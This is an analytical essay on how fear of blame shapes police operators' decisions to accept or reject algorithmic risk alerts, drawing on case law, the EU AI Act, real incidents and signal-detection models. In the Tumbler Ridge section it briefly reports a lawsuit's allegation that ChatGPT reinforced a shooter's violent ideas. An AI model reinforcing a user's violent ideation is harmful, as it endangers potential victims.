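Police can, however, be liable for injuries they cause themselves. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), officers arresting a suspected drug dealer in the street knocked over and injured a 76-year-old woman, and the Supreme Court held the police liable. Police can also owe a duty if they take responsibility for someone's safety. An operator who silently rejects an alert is unlikely to make her force liable in negligence, but that could change if she had assured the person at risk that officers were on their way.

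This part of the law therefore treats a wrong acceptance more severely than a wrong rejection. An innocent man can sue if an operator sends officers to his home and they carelessly injure him, but a woman usually cannot sue, at least in negligence, if the operator sends nobody and her flagged husband injures her. Accepting an alert can also create other legal problems. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, list duties under administrative, human-rights, data-protection and equality law that apply when police use such tools. One of their examples is the Gangs Matrix, a London police database. Officers stopped and searched the people listed in it more often than the general population.

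A family that cannot sue for negligence may still have a human-rights claim. The Supreme Court let Michael's family pursue one under Article 2. In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD* (2018), it upheld compensation for two victims of John Worboys, a taxi driver who drugged and sexually assaulted his passengers. The police had done a poor job of investigating reports about him. The court held that serious failures in a particular investigation can breach Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits inhuman treatment, even if the force's general procedures are sound.

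*DSD* helps a family most if somebody had already reported a crime, because a risk score is not a report that anyone has been attacked. But if the score drew attention to an allegation of rape that police had never properly investigated, the victim could complain about the investigation without proving that the score was right.

Federal law gives American families even less to rely on. In *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had recorded repeated signs that a man was beating his four-year-old son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not generally require the state to protect Joshua from his father. The courts make an exception for people in state custody, and some lower courts make another where officials created the danger themselves.

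In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Jessica Gonzales had no constitutional right to have the police enforce her restraining order against her estranged husband. He had taken their three daughters, and she repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to find him, but they did not. He killed the girls. A Colorado statute directed officers to use every reasonable means to enforce such orders. If a court order backed by a statute did not create that right, a software alert is very unlikely to do so.

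American governments sometimes pay in other ways. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school. Staff closed the tip without passing it to the local field office, and the next month he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. In 2022 the federal government settled the families' claims for $127.5 million without admitting fault. However, that tip was much more like a neighbour's call about a man with a knife than a risk score.

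### Can an officer face punishment personally?

Officers rarely pay compensation themselves. In England and Wales, the Police Act 1996 makes the chief constable liable for wrongs that officers commit on duty, and human-rights claims are normally brought against the force. In Spain, a family claims from the state, which must then seek to recover the money from any official who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Magro Servet's account of the VioGén case mentions no penalty for the officers.

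Americans can sue officers by name, but the employer nearly always pays. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz reported that governments paid 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs received in the civil-rights cases against police she studied from 2006 to 2011.

Discipline is a greater personal risk. The Police (Conduct) Regulations 2020 require officers in England and Wales to be diligent and to follow lawful orders and force policies. A breach counts as misconduct if it is serious enough to justify disciplinary action, and as gross misconduct if it could justify dismissal. A lesser mistake may lead only to a review of what the officer can learn from it. The people deciding the case need only find that misconduct is more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. Civilian analysts may also handle alerts, but they answer to their employer under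 a different procedure.

An officer can fail in these duties even if her force has not breached Article 2. In 2000, a man awaiting trial for theft shot dead Giles Van Colle, who was due to give evidence against him. The detective in charge had known of threatening phone calls to Van Colle, and a disciplinary panel fined the detective five days' pay for lack of diligence. Van Colle's parents sued the force, but in 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the police had not breached Article 2. The court reasoned that the detective could not have foreseen a real and immediate threat to life from what he knew.

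The same could happen after a rejected alert. A panel might find that an operator should have opened a record or rung a colleague, even if nothing in the record would have revealed a danger of death. A wrong rejection is not misconduct merely because the crime happened. The outcome could also depend on the force's rules. If they require a visit to every flagged person within 24 hours, an operator who decides against one may have committed misconduct by disobeying the policy, even if she was right to think the alert weak. If the rules leave the decision to her judgement, the panel has to consider how she used it.

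Criminal punishment is possible in extreme cases. In *R v Dytham* (1979), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a constable who stood by while a man was beaten to death outside a nightclub. Prosecutors had to prove that he wilfully neglected his duty. Florida prosecutors charged Scot Peterson, the sheriff's deputy who stayed outside the Parkland school building during the shooting, but a jury acquitted him in 2023. Both men were accused of failing to act while violence was already happening. An operator who considers a risk score and decides it is mistaken has done something very different, and it would be hard to prove that she wilfully neglected her duty.

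### What EU law expects of the reviewer

European Union law, which no longer governs British police, regulates the job of the person who reviews an alert as well as who pays afterwards. The AI Act of 2024 classes systems as high-risk if they help police assess whether a person may offend or become a victim. Its list of high-risk systems does not mention forecasts that mark only places.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and decide "to disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a force formally allowed an operator to reject alerts but told her never to do so, she would have little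 authority.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the earlier one applies to the listed uses, which include these police systems. Some police software may fall outside the Act because it covers only systems that meet its definition of artificial intelligence. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez could not establish whether VioGén used artificial intelligence because the authorities had not published its algorithm.

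The Act does not make an operator immune from discipline. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the makers and users of systems, and a force could still punish a reviewer who rejected an alert without reading it. But she could point to these articles if her force had never trained her, or had treated disagreement with the software as misconduct in itself. A rule like the one in the 2016 Spanish case, which let officers raise a risk level but never lower it, also seems hard to reconcile with Article 14. A government might argue that the Act requires only "appropriate and proportionate" oversight.

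A 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice already gives some reviewers clearer instructions. The case, *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres*, concerned a system that checks airline passengers' data against police databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five in six of the people it matched were false positives.

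The court held that a person must review each match before the passenger-data unit passes it on for further action. National authorities must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking whether the matched person may in fact be involved in serious crime and whether the system has discriminated. Reviewers must also document their work. If a reviewer and the system disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion where appropriate.

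Because so many matches are false, a reviewer's job is mostly to reject them. If a passenger she cleared later commits an attack, her superiors can check her decision against the criteria she had to apply. They may find she ignored one of the criteria, but they cannot fault her simply for disagreeing with the computer.

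## Why is a wrong rejection harder to defend than a wrong acceptance?

A wrong rejection tends to look worse than a wrong acceptance to an operator's inspector, to reporters and to a bereaved family, even if rejecting the alert was the better decision. English negligence law usually treats a wrong acceptance more severely, but the operator may have to explain herself to these people long before a judge hears any case.

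### A wrong acceptance can pass for success

A forecast marks a street for burglary, the sergeant sends a car, and nobody breaks in. The patrol may have scared a burglar away, or no burglar may have been coming, but the sergeant can count the shift as a success either way. If he keeps the car for other work and two houses on the street are burgled, everyone can see that the forecast was right and that he did not act on it.

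The force with 1,070 alerts shows how lopsided the results can look. Of the people it flagged, 80 were going to offend and 990 were not. Suppose officers visit all of them and stop half of the 80 from offending. Then 40 people offend anyway, and the other 1,030, or 96% of those visited, do not offend that year. The visits made a difference for only 40 of the 1,030, and nobody can tell which 40. If operators had instead rejected every alert, 80 offences would have followed, each with a rejected warning on file.

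Accepting an alert can produce evidence in its favour. One officer told Babuta and Oswald that when police "pile loads of resources into a certain area" the result is "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A patrol looking for burglars may find a teenager with cannabis, and his arrest adds to the crime figures for the street. The shift then looks productive even though the burglary forecast was wrong.

A researcher could estimate how much crime the visits prevent by comparing flagged people whom police visited with similar people whom they did not. This would test the overall policy but would not show that any particular visit was pointless, so the operator who ordered it would still be safe from criticism.

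A wrong rejection can also stay hidden. The police never hear about much domestic and sexual violence, so an operator who rejects a correct alert about it may never learn of her mistake. Killings, however, nearly always come to light. The difference in visibility between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances should therefore be greatest for the gravest crimes, where an operator also has the most reason to fear blame.

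### The warning on file

Before police forces used risk scores, a man with no recent arrests could kill his wife without anybody asking why police had not visited him the week before. Once software has flagged him, people will ask, and if the software logs what its users do, an investigator can look up the man's name, the date of the warning and the account of the operator who dismissed it. The log won't name the man's doctor or brother, even though they may have missed stronger signs of danger.

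The log also records accepted alerts, but investigators have little reason to look at them. They begin with a death and work back to the decisions before it. The hundreds of alerts that the operator correctly dismissed will not come up unless she mentions them, and doing so in front of a grieving family may sound like an excuse.

When an operator rejects an alert, her own notes can later count against her. She might write "all talk, no further action" about a man who has made empty threats for ten years. That is a fair summary of his file when she writes it, but it sounds callous if he stabs someone a few days later. A colleague who accepts the alert and sends a car never has to record a reason for dismissing the threat.

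### Only departures need reasons

In many police forces, following the software is the norm. An officer who skips a marked street might have to choose a reason from a menu, while one who goes there doesn't have to explain. Lungo and Johnson, in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, draw on research with American police chiefs at the University of Virginia, which found that some agencies had strict policies on when technology may replace human discretion and others had none. Without a policy, officers are likely to follow custom, and a recruit who sees her colleagues follow the map every night will assume that she needs a reason not to.

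An operator who accepts a bad alert can say that she followed procedure, but one who rejects a good alert has to show that her own judgement was sound after the alert has proved correct. Others may also distrust that judgement from the start. Another officer whom Babuta and Oswald interviewed said that "professional judgement might just be another word for bias". A colleague who follows the score seldom faces the same suspicion, although the score may be based on biased arrest records.

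People often judge harm that someone causes by acting more harshly than harm that someone fails to prevent. This should favour the operator who sends nobody. A rule that expects a visit removes much of that advantage, because staying away then looks like a decision in its own right. If a force instead told its staff never to visit anyone based on a score alone, the operator who sent a car without a second source would be the one who had to justify the decision.

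### Sharing the blame

Police arrested Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, at gunpoint while she was looking after her four grandchildren. They wanted her for frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She left jail on 24 December 2025. In their article, Lungo and Johnson give her time in jail as two months in one place and more than five in another. They write that "facial recognition software had incorrectly connected her" to the crimes. That is true, but it emphasizes the software, which did not decide to arrest her.

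An operator who accepts a bad alert can point to the program, the company that sold it, the managers who bought it, and whoever set its threshold, the level of confidence at which it produces an alert. A low threshold catches more real threats but causes more false alarms. Lungo and Johnson note that vendors or agencies often set the threshold quietly, although it determines when police action begins. The operator can therefore truthfully say that somebody else chose how many false alarms she would receive.

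The operator who rejects a correct alert, by contrast, has no one to share the blame with. The program was right, its maker can say so, and her managers can claim they gave her a tool that worked. Her best defence may be that the same tool had sent her dozens of false alarms, but to support her, the managers would have to admit that they had bought a poor system or set it up badly.

### Two warnings that came true

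There is no well-known case of an officer rejecting a crime forecast that then proved right. The closest public examples involve other kinds of warnings. In each, staff had to decide whether to pass the warning on, and other people later judged their decision.

On 5 January 2018, someone close to Nikolas Cruz, the Parkland gunman, rang the FBI's tip line. According to the bureau's statement in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*, the caller described Cruz's guns, his desire to kill people and the possibility that he would attack a school. The employee who took the call found an earlier tip about a YouTube comment under his name: "I'm going to be a professional school shooter." She consulted her supervisor, the FBI's deputy director told senators (WFSU, 2018), and the tip went no further. Fox News reported that nobody documented that conversation and that the employee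 had not asked the caller the standard probing questions.

Two days after Cruz killed 17 people at the school, the FBI admitted that its staff had broken protocol, which required them to treat the call as a potential threat to life and send it to the Miami field office. The families waited 20 months to hear whether anyone had been disciplined. In November 2019, the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, told a Senate committee that one of the two people mainly involved had been reassigned and the other was "no longer with the FBI". Ryan Petty, whose daughter died in the attack, replied, "Simply reassigning someone is not enough", according to the Miami Herald's *FBI director says two employees were disciplined for botched Parkland shooter tips*.

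The tip line received an average of 2,101 calls a day in 2017, according to *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect* (MPR News, 2018). Investigators could still trace a single call to two people, and closing the tip clearly departed from a written protocol. The missing record of the supervisor's conversation may have made it harder to divide responsibility between them. The school district also reassigned three assistant principals and a security specialist after a state commission found that staff had joked about which of them Cruz would come for first (WLRN, 2018). The district would not say why it chose those four.

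But the call was far stronger evidence than a risk score, so the two FBI employees may have lost their posts because their decision was bad, not just because a massacre followed. The case does not show what would have happened to someone who closed a vague tip for good reasons. By 2019, the line was receiving about 60 potential threats to life a day, so its staff must often have to make such decisions. The FBI also replaced the call centre's leaders and, according to another WLRN report (2018), planned to add staff qualified to analyse tips as well as take calls, so it did not treat the failure as purely personal.

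In June 2025, software at OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The leaders decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm, and closed the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

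Most of the public blame has fallen on OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He apologised, but the premier of British Columbia called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits from survivors, relatives, the province and the school district, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting the police. If so, the employees' advice is now evidence against the leaders who rejected it. Had the leaders followed the advice and the police found nothing, few people outside Van Rootselaar's family would have heard of it.

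OpenAI's rules were the reverse of the FBI's, with silence as the default and a special reason needed for a referral. Canadian law did not require the company to report the account, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI also says it applied its threshold correctly, but this has done little to quiet its critics. A rule that favours rejection may therefore protect an operator from her own managers without persuading the public that she was right.

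The case is limited as evidence about police work. The province also accuses ChatGPT of reinforcing the shooter's violent ideas, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, so the failure to warn is only part of its complaint. A rich company also attracts lawsuits that a constable would not. Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved anyone, because local police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The courts have not settled the matter, and OpenAI asked the judge in November to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn and that none of more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school.

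Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had made its criteria for referrals more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and under the new criteria the company would have reported Van Rootselaar. Blame for the shooting cannot explain the whole change, since O'Leary dated some of the work to several months earlier, but the company also promised to keep strengthening the criteria in response to the shooting.

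OpenAI later announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown by outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals had risen or how many sent police to harmless people. The announcement linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference. OpenAI has said it considers the distress that needless police contact can cause, but such contact rarely makes the news. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) finds the wish to hold someone responsible for Tumbler Ridge understandable, but warns that making chatbot companies legally liable for whether they report private conversations to police would create its own risks.

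### False alarms that became public

On 20 October 2025, a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, wrongly flagged a crisp packet as a gun. Taki Allen, a 17-year-old pupil, was sitting outside after football practice. Police drew their weapons, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They then found the packet, so they could hardly claim to have prevented a shooting.

The school's principal told parents that district safety staff had reviewed this alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. She had not realised it was cancelled when she reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. The staff who correctly rejected the alert barely feature in the story, much as operators get little credit for the many alerts they dismiss correctly.

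Lungo and Johnson attribute the incident to technical flaws and misplaced faith in technology, without singling out any official. After Parkland, by contrast, senators wanted to know which employees had been punished for the mistake. However, Lungo and Johnson were writing an opinion article, which is a poor guide to who was disciplined. The officers who went to the school also had a strong defence, because police can hardly ignore a report of a gun there. The case shows that a wrong acceptance can cause a public scandal, but not that those responsible escaped the consequences.

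Police have faced more serious consequences for accepting false facial-recognition matches. In 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shop's security footage. In 2024, the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to forbid arrests based only on such a match. Before that settlement, another false match had led Detroit police to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The police chief, James White, blamed poor investigative work and defended the technology. Because he wanted to keep using the software, the detective who had accepted the match could not share the blame with it, as Elish's account of moral crumple zones would predict.

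These errors came to light because the software made a claim about something that had already happened. Someone accused of a past theft may be able to prove that she was elsewhere, and an officer can look inside a crisp packet. A man flagged as likely to commit violence within two years cannot offer an alibi, because the predicted crime has not happened. If police visit him and he stays out of trouble, he cannot prove that he would have done so without the visit.

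### When accepting becomes the greater risk

A person who cannot disprove a forecast can still complain about what police did with it. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, repeatedly sent deputies to the homes of people its points system had flagged. Deputies fined some families for violations such as overgrown grass. Journalists exposed the programme in 2020, and residents sued. In 2024, the office admitted it had violated their constitutional rights and paid $105,000 to settle the case.

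These were crime forecasts, unlike the camera alert or the face matches. The residents did not have to show that the forecasts were wrong, because the visits did the damage. Reporters and lawyers could piece together the deputies' records of visits and fines, but this took years. A single polite visit would probably have gone unnoticed. The settlement also concerned the programme, not a particular deputy's decision to knock on a door.

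How hard a wrong acceptance is to defend depends more on how much force police use than on almost anything else. If an officer had shot and killed Taki Allen, the false alarm would have led to a grieving family and an official inquiry, just like a wrong rejection that ends in a killing. The operator who sent armed officers would have had to explain why she trusted the alert, which would be especially hard if the same system had raised false alarms at other schools, or if her force's rules required her to check the picture first.

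Most place forecasts are at the other extreme. If an officer skips a marked street and someone steals a bicycle there, the theft is one of thousands, and probably nobody will compare it with that night's map. Driving down the street unnecessarily does little harm either. Neither mistake is likely to get the officer into trouble, so she has little reason to choose her route out of fear of blame.

The imbalance is greatest when an alert flags a man as a possible killer and the recommended response is only a visit. If the operator rejects the alert and the man kills someone, her name may become known nationwide. If she sends an officer to a harmless man, he may be frightened and angry, and his neighbours may talk, but he will find it very hard to show that the visit was a mistake.

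## At what level of doubt does accepting become safer for the operator?

An operator who thinks an alert is probably wrong may still be safer accepting it, depending on how likely the alert is to be right and how badly each kind of mistake would hurt her. Her acceptance threshold is the lowest probability of being right at which she will accept an alert. Simple algebra gives the threshold a self-interested operator would set.

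Let p be her estimate of the probability that the alert is right, R the cost to her of a wrong rejection, and A the cost to her of a wrong acceptance. Correct decisions cost her nothing. If she rejects the alert, her expected cost is pR. If she accepts it, her expected cost is (1 − p)A. Accepting is safer when pR is greater than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

p > A ÷ (A + R).

If a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection would be equally bad for the operator, the threshold is 50%. If she and the public both count a wrong rejection as three times as bad as a wrong acceptance (A = 1, R = 3), the threshold is 25%. An operator who then accepts an alert with a 30% chance of being right is weighing the two errors as the public would want, not being defensive, even though she expects the alert to be wrong.

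But people can blame her only for mistakes that come to light, and a wrong acceptance can pass for a success. Suppose that 90% of wrong rejections come to light but only 20% of wrong acceptances do. Her expected cost for a wrong rejection is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and for a wrong acceptance it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Her threshold falls to

0.2 ÷ (2.7 + 0.2) ≈ 7%.

If an alert's chance of being right is between 7% and 25%, accepting it is better for the operator and worse for the public. This table uses 1,000 hypothetical alerts whose chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 50%. In it, a wrong acceptance counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong rejection counts as 3.

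| | Threshold of 25% | Threshold of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts accepted** | 500 | 862 |
| **Wrong acceptances** | 313 | 617 |
| **Wrong rejections** | 63 | 5 |
| **Cost to the public** | 500 | 631 |
| **Expected cost to the operator** | 231 | 136 |

At the lower threshold, the operator accepts about 362 more alerts, about 304 of them wrong and 58 right. The public is 26% worse off, while her own expected loss falls by 41%. Her managers may think she has improved, because very few crimes now follow alerts she rejected.

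The gap between the thresholds comes entirely from the difference in visibility. If both errors came to light equally often, whether 90% of the time or 5%, her threshold would be 25%. The size of the harm depends on how many alerts have a chance of being right that lies between the two thresholds. If every alert had either a 2% or a 60% chance of being right, she would make the same decisions at both thresholds. In the earlier example of a force with 1,070 alerts, 7.5% were right, which is just above her threshold. If she knew nothing else about the people named in the alerts, she would accept them all, while an operator with a threshold of 25% would reject them all.

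The right threshold also depends on the police response. If accepting an alert means only a phone call, a missed killing may be hundreds of times as bad as a wasted call. The public would then want the operator to accept alerts with less than a 1% chance of being right, and fear of blame would lead her to accept few others.

### Advice that is costly to overrule

An alert also gives the operator information, so she should be more willing to send a patrol when there is one. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) distinguishes this sensible response from the pressure to comply.

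Their model concerns a choice between a safe action and a risky one. A judge, for example, can jail a defendant, which is safe, or release him, which is risky. For a police operator, sending someone is the safe action and sending nobody is the risky one, so an alert is a recommendation to play safe. The model has four steps:

1. The software's designer chooses a rule that turns the machine's information into one of two recommendations, safe or risky.
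2. A case arises. The human and the machine share some facts about it, and each also has private information. The judge may have heard the defendant answer questions, while the machine draws on patterns in a large set of past cases.
3. The human sees the recommendation, but not the machine's private information, and chooses an action.
4. The outcome turns out good or bad, and the designer and the human each bear their costs.

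The designer and the human agree about how bad the two ordinary mistakes are, but the human faces an extra penalty, D, if she takes the risky action against a safe recommendation and the outcome is bad. This lowers her threshold from A ÷ (A + R) to A ÷ (A + R + D). With A = 1 and R = 3, a penalty of 10.5 would lower it from 25% to 7%, the same drop that the difference in visibility caused.

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with a game. The human and the machine each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The machine recommends the safe action if its number is above 0.5. With A = 1 and R = 3, a human with no recommendation would take the risk only if her own number was 0.25 or less. If the machine recommends the safe action, she should lower this cutoff to 0.125, because she now knows that the machine's number is above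 0.5. A penalty of 10.5 lowers the cutoff again, to about 0.03, and only this last reduction is excessive caution.

The recommendation still helps a lot in this game, even with the penalty. The average loss per case is 0.375 without the recommendation, 0.188 with the recommendation alone and 0.204 with both the recommendation and the penalty. However, McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none if the machine has much less information than the human. Suppose software flagged people at random, and an operator knew from her own work that some had a 10% chance of offending and others 40%. Without the software, she would send officers only to the second group. With a threshold of 7% for flagged people, she would send officers to everyone the software flagged.

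They also show that if overruling a recommendation carries a penalty, the designer should issue it less often, so that the extra caution harms fewer decisions. In the game with A = 1, R = 3 and a penalty of 10.5, the best rule recommends safety in 46% of cases instead of 50%. This change recovers only about 8% of the loss the penalty causes.

The general result rests on several assumptions. The human's private information must be independent of the machine's, given the facts they share. Each side's information must reduce to a single number, with a higher number always meaning a greater risk. The information must vary smoothly, and the machine must have a single best cutoff when there is no penalty. Even then, the proof covers only small penalties. The human must also know how the machine chooses its recommendations. This is doubtful in policing, since most of the Los Angeles officers Brayne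 observed did not understand their software.

A low threshold does not by itself prove that an operator fears blame, because the penalty could also come from how she feels about her own mistakes. People often feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and an operator who treats the software's advice as her starting point may feel worse about a mistake if she made it by going against that advice. If such mistakes felt twice as bad to her, her threshold would fall from 25% to 14%, even if nobody else ever heard of them.

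McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty that applies whenever the human departs from the recommendation, rightly or wrongly. A form that the operator must fill in whenever she rejects an alert would be such a penalty. If the form adds a penalty of d, her threshold becomes (A − d) ÷ (A + R). For the operator who expects a penalty of only 0.2 for a wrong acceptance, a form that adds 0.1 halves the threshold to about 3%. If the form adds more than 0.2, she is better off accepting even an alert that she knows to be wrong.

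Some evidence suggests that recommendations change how risky a decision is for the person making it, as well as informing the decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The advice encouraged judges to take a risk, perhaps because it would protect them from blame if the decision went wrong.

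### Telling alerts apart and saying yes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect things under uncertainty, treats an operator's ability to tell right alerts from wrong ones separately from her readiness to accept them. In this theory, alerts vary in how convincing they seem to her. Right alerts seem more convincing on average, but some wrong ones seem just as convincing. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between how convincing right and wrong alerts seem on average, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she cannot tell them apart.

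Her readiness to say yes depends on her response criterion, β. This is how many times more likely her evidence must be if the alert is right than if it is wrong before she will accept it. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best criterion depends on how common true signals are and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the notation used here,

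β = (A ÷ R) × (wrong alerts ÷ right alerts).

β is the acceptance threshold expressed as strength of evidence. For the force with 80 right alerts and 990 wrong ones, a threshold of 25% gives a β of about 4.1. The operator should accept an alert only if she knows something about the person that is at least 4.1 times as common among people who will offend as among those who will not. A report of a recent threat might be enough. With a threshold of 7%, β is about 0.9, so she accepts unless her evidence suggests the person will not offend.

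The table shows what would happen to those 1,070 alerts if the operator's impressions followed the standard bell curves of signal detection theory.

| Operator's sensitivity | Threshold | Right alerts accepted, out of 80 | Wrong alerts accepted, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d′ = 1** | 25% | 14 | 27 |
| **d′ = 1** | 7% | 58 | 336 |
| **d′ = 2** | 25% | 49 | 43 |
| **d′ = 2** | 7% | 68 | 168 |

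Fear makes both operators accept more alerts, whether right or wrong, but it does less damage if the operator is good at telling the two apart. A police force that counts only wrong acceptances could mistake a frightened operator for an unskilled one and send her for training that wouldn't reduce her fear.

An operator who trusts the software too much will also accept more alerts of both kinds, so a researcher cannot use these counts to distinguish defensive decisions from automation bias. To separate the two, the researcher could ask the operator to estimate p before she decides. If she says 10% and still sends a patrol, she is not doing so because she trusts the alert too much. She might still have a good reason to send it if the possible crime was serious enough.

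It is also correct for officers to be somewhat more ready to act after an alert. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an alert system should use a lower threshold for acting when the system gives an alert than when it does not. Finding that officers search more readily after an alert therefore does not by itself show that they are doing anything wrong.

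People also adjust less than these formulas require. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews many experiments in which people moved their cutoffs too little in response to rewards, penalties and the frequency of true signals. In the worked example, the operator should accept an alert when the odds against its being right are at most 3 to 1, but fear raises that limit to 13.5 to 1. If she moved only halfway between these limits on a logarithmic scale, her threshold would be about 14%, and she would accept 228 extra alerts instead of 362. But if she adjusted too little for how rare the crime is, she would accept too many alerts even without fear.

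Professional tennis provides some evidence that people's decisions at work shift when one kind of mistake has worse consequences than another. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, check it. Correcting a wrong "in" call usually settled the point, but a wrong "out" call had already stopped play, so the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which could cause another argument. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials became more willing to call close balls in. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed within 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among those that landed within 20 mm inside it.

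The researchers found no evidence that overall accuracy got worse, so the officials seem to have changed their criterion without losing skill. Hawk-Eye corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls, which suggests that officials cared more about how unpleasant a correction would be than about how likely it was. But only seven of the 35 tournaments took place without Hawk-Eye challenges. When Almog and colleagues compared only events observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. The officials also made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, whereas a police operator sees the alert first.

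### Too few patrols

Accepting an alert usually takes a patrol away from other work, whether or not the alert is right. If leaving that work undone brings the operator blame of k, her threshold becomes (A + k) ÷ (A + R). With A = 0.2 and R = 2.7, a k of about 0.5 raises the threshold from 7% to 25%. She might be blamed that much if the patrol would otherwise have answered an emergency call, but probably not if it would have made a routine check that nobody would miss. The public loses the patrol's other work too, so its best threshold also rises, to above 25%.

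Fear of blame may not change the operator's choices if the number of patrols is fixed. Suppose she can respond to only 200 of the 1,000 alerts in the worked example. She will choose the 200 most likely to be right, those with a chance above 40%, as would an operator who cared only about the public. Their choices differ only if there are enough patrols for more than 500 alerts. This assumes that all the alerts concern similar crimes. If some name possible killers and others possible burglars, a frightened operator may send her few patrols after very unlikely killers and neglect likely burglaries.

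A shortage of patrols also does little to deter an analyst from accepting an alert if she can do so by passing it to another unit. She avoids the risk of wrongly rejecting it, and the other unit has to find the officers.

### Repeated false alarms

Officers who waste an evening on a wrongly accepted alert will notice the mistake, even if the public never does. If an operator keeps sending colleagues to quiet streets, they may stop taking her seriously. Suppose that her penalty for a false alarm, A, starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 after each one. After 10 false alarms, A is 0.4 and her threshold is 13%. After 35, her threshold is back to 25%. After 100, it is 45%, so she rejects many alerts that the public would want her to accept.

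*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) presents an economic model of an expert who recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about her ability, or a risky one, which may visibly succeed or fail. Without a bonus for success, she recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is above L ÷ (L + G), where L is the damage failure would do to her reputation and G is the benefit of success. The operator's threshold has the same form. If failure hurts respected experts more, and success does not make up for it, they need stronger evidence before taking a risk.

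Which choice is riskier for a police operator depends on who sees her mistakes. The public is more likely to see a mistake if she wrongly rejects an alert, while her colleagues see one when she accepts an alert that sends them on a pointless visit. A respected analyst may therefore have more to lose from either mistake, and her reputation could make her more or less willing to accept a doubtful alert.

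Career worries can discourage rejection even if observers are fair. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), observers judge an adviser by the average quality of risky recommendations, because they cannot see how confident she was in each one. The same reasoning applies to the worked example, where an operator who rejects alerts with less than a 25% chance of being right is wrong in 12.5% of her rejections on average. If she rejects an alert with a 24% chance of being right, she is almost twice as likely to be wrong as observers expect. If accepting it would reveal nothing about her judgement, she can expect rejecting it to damage her reputation. She may then accept it even though she and the public would both prefer that she reject it.

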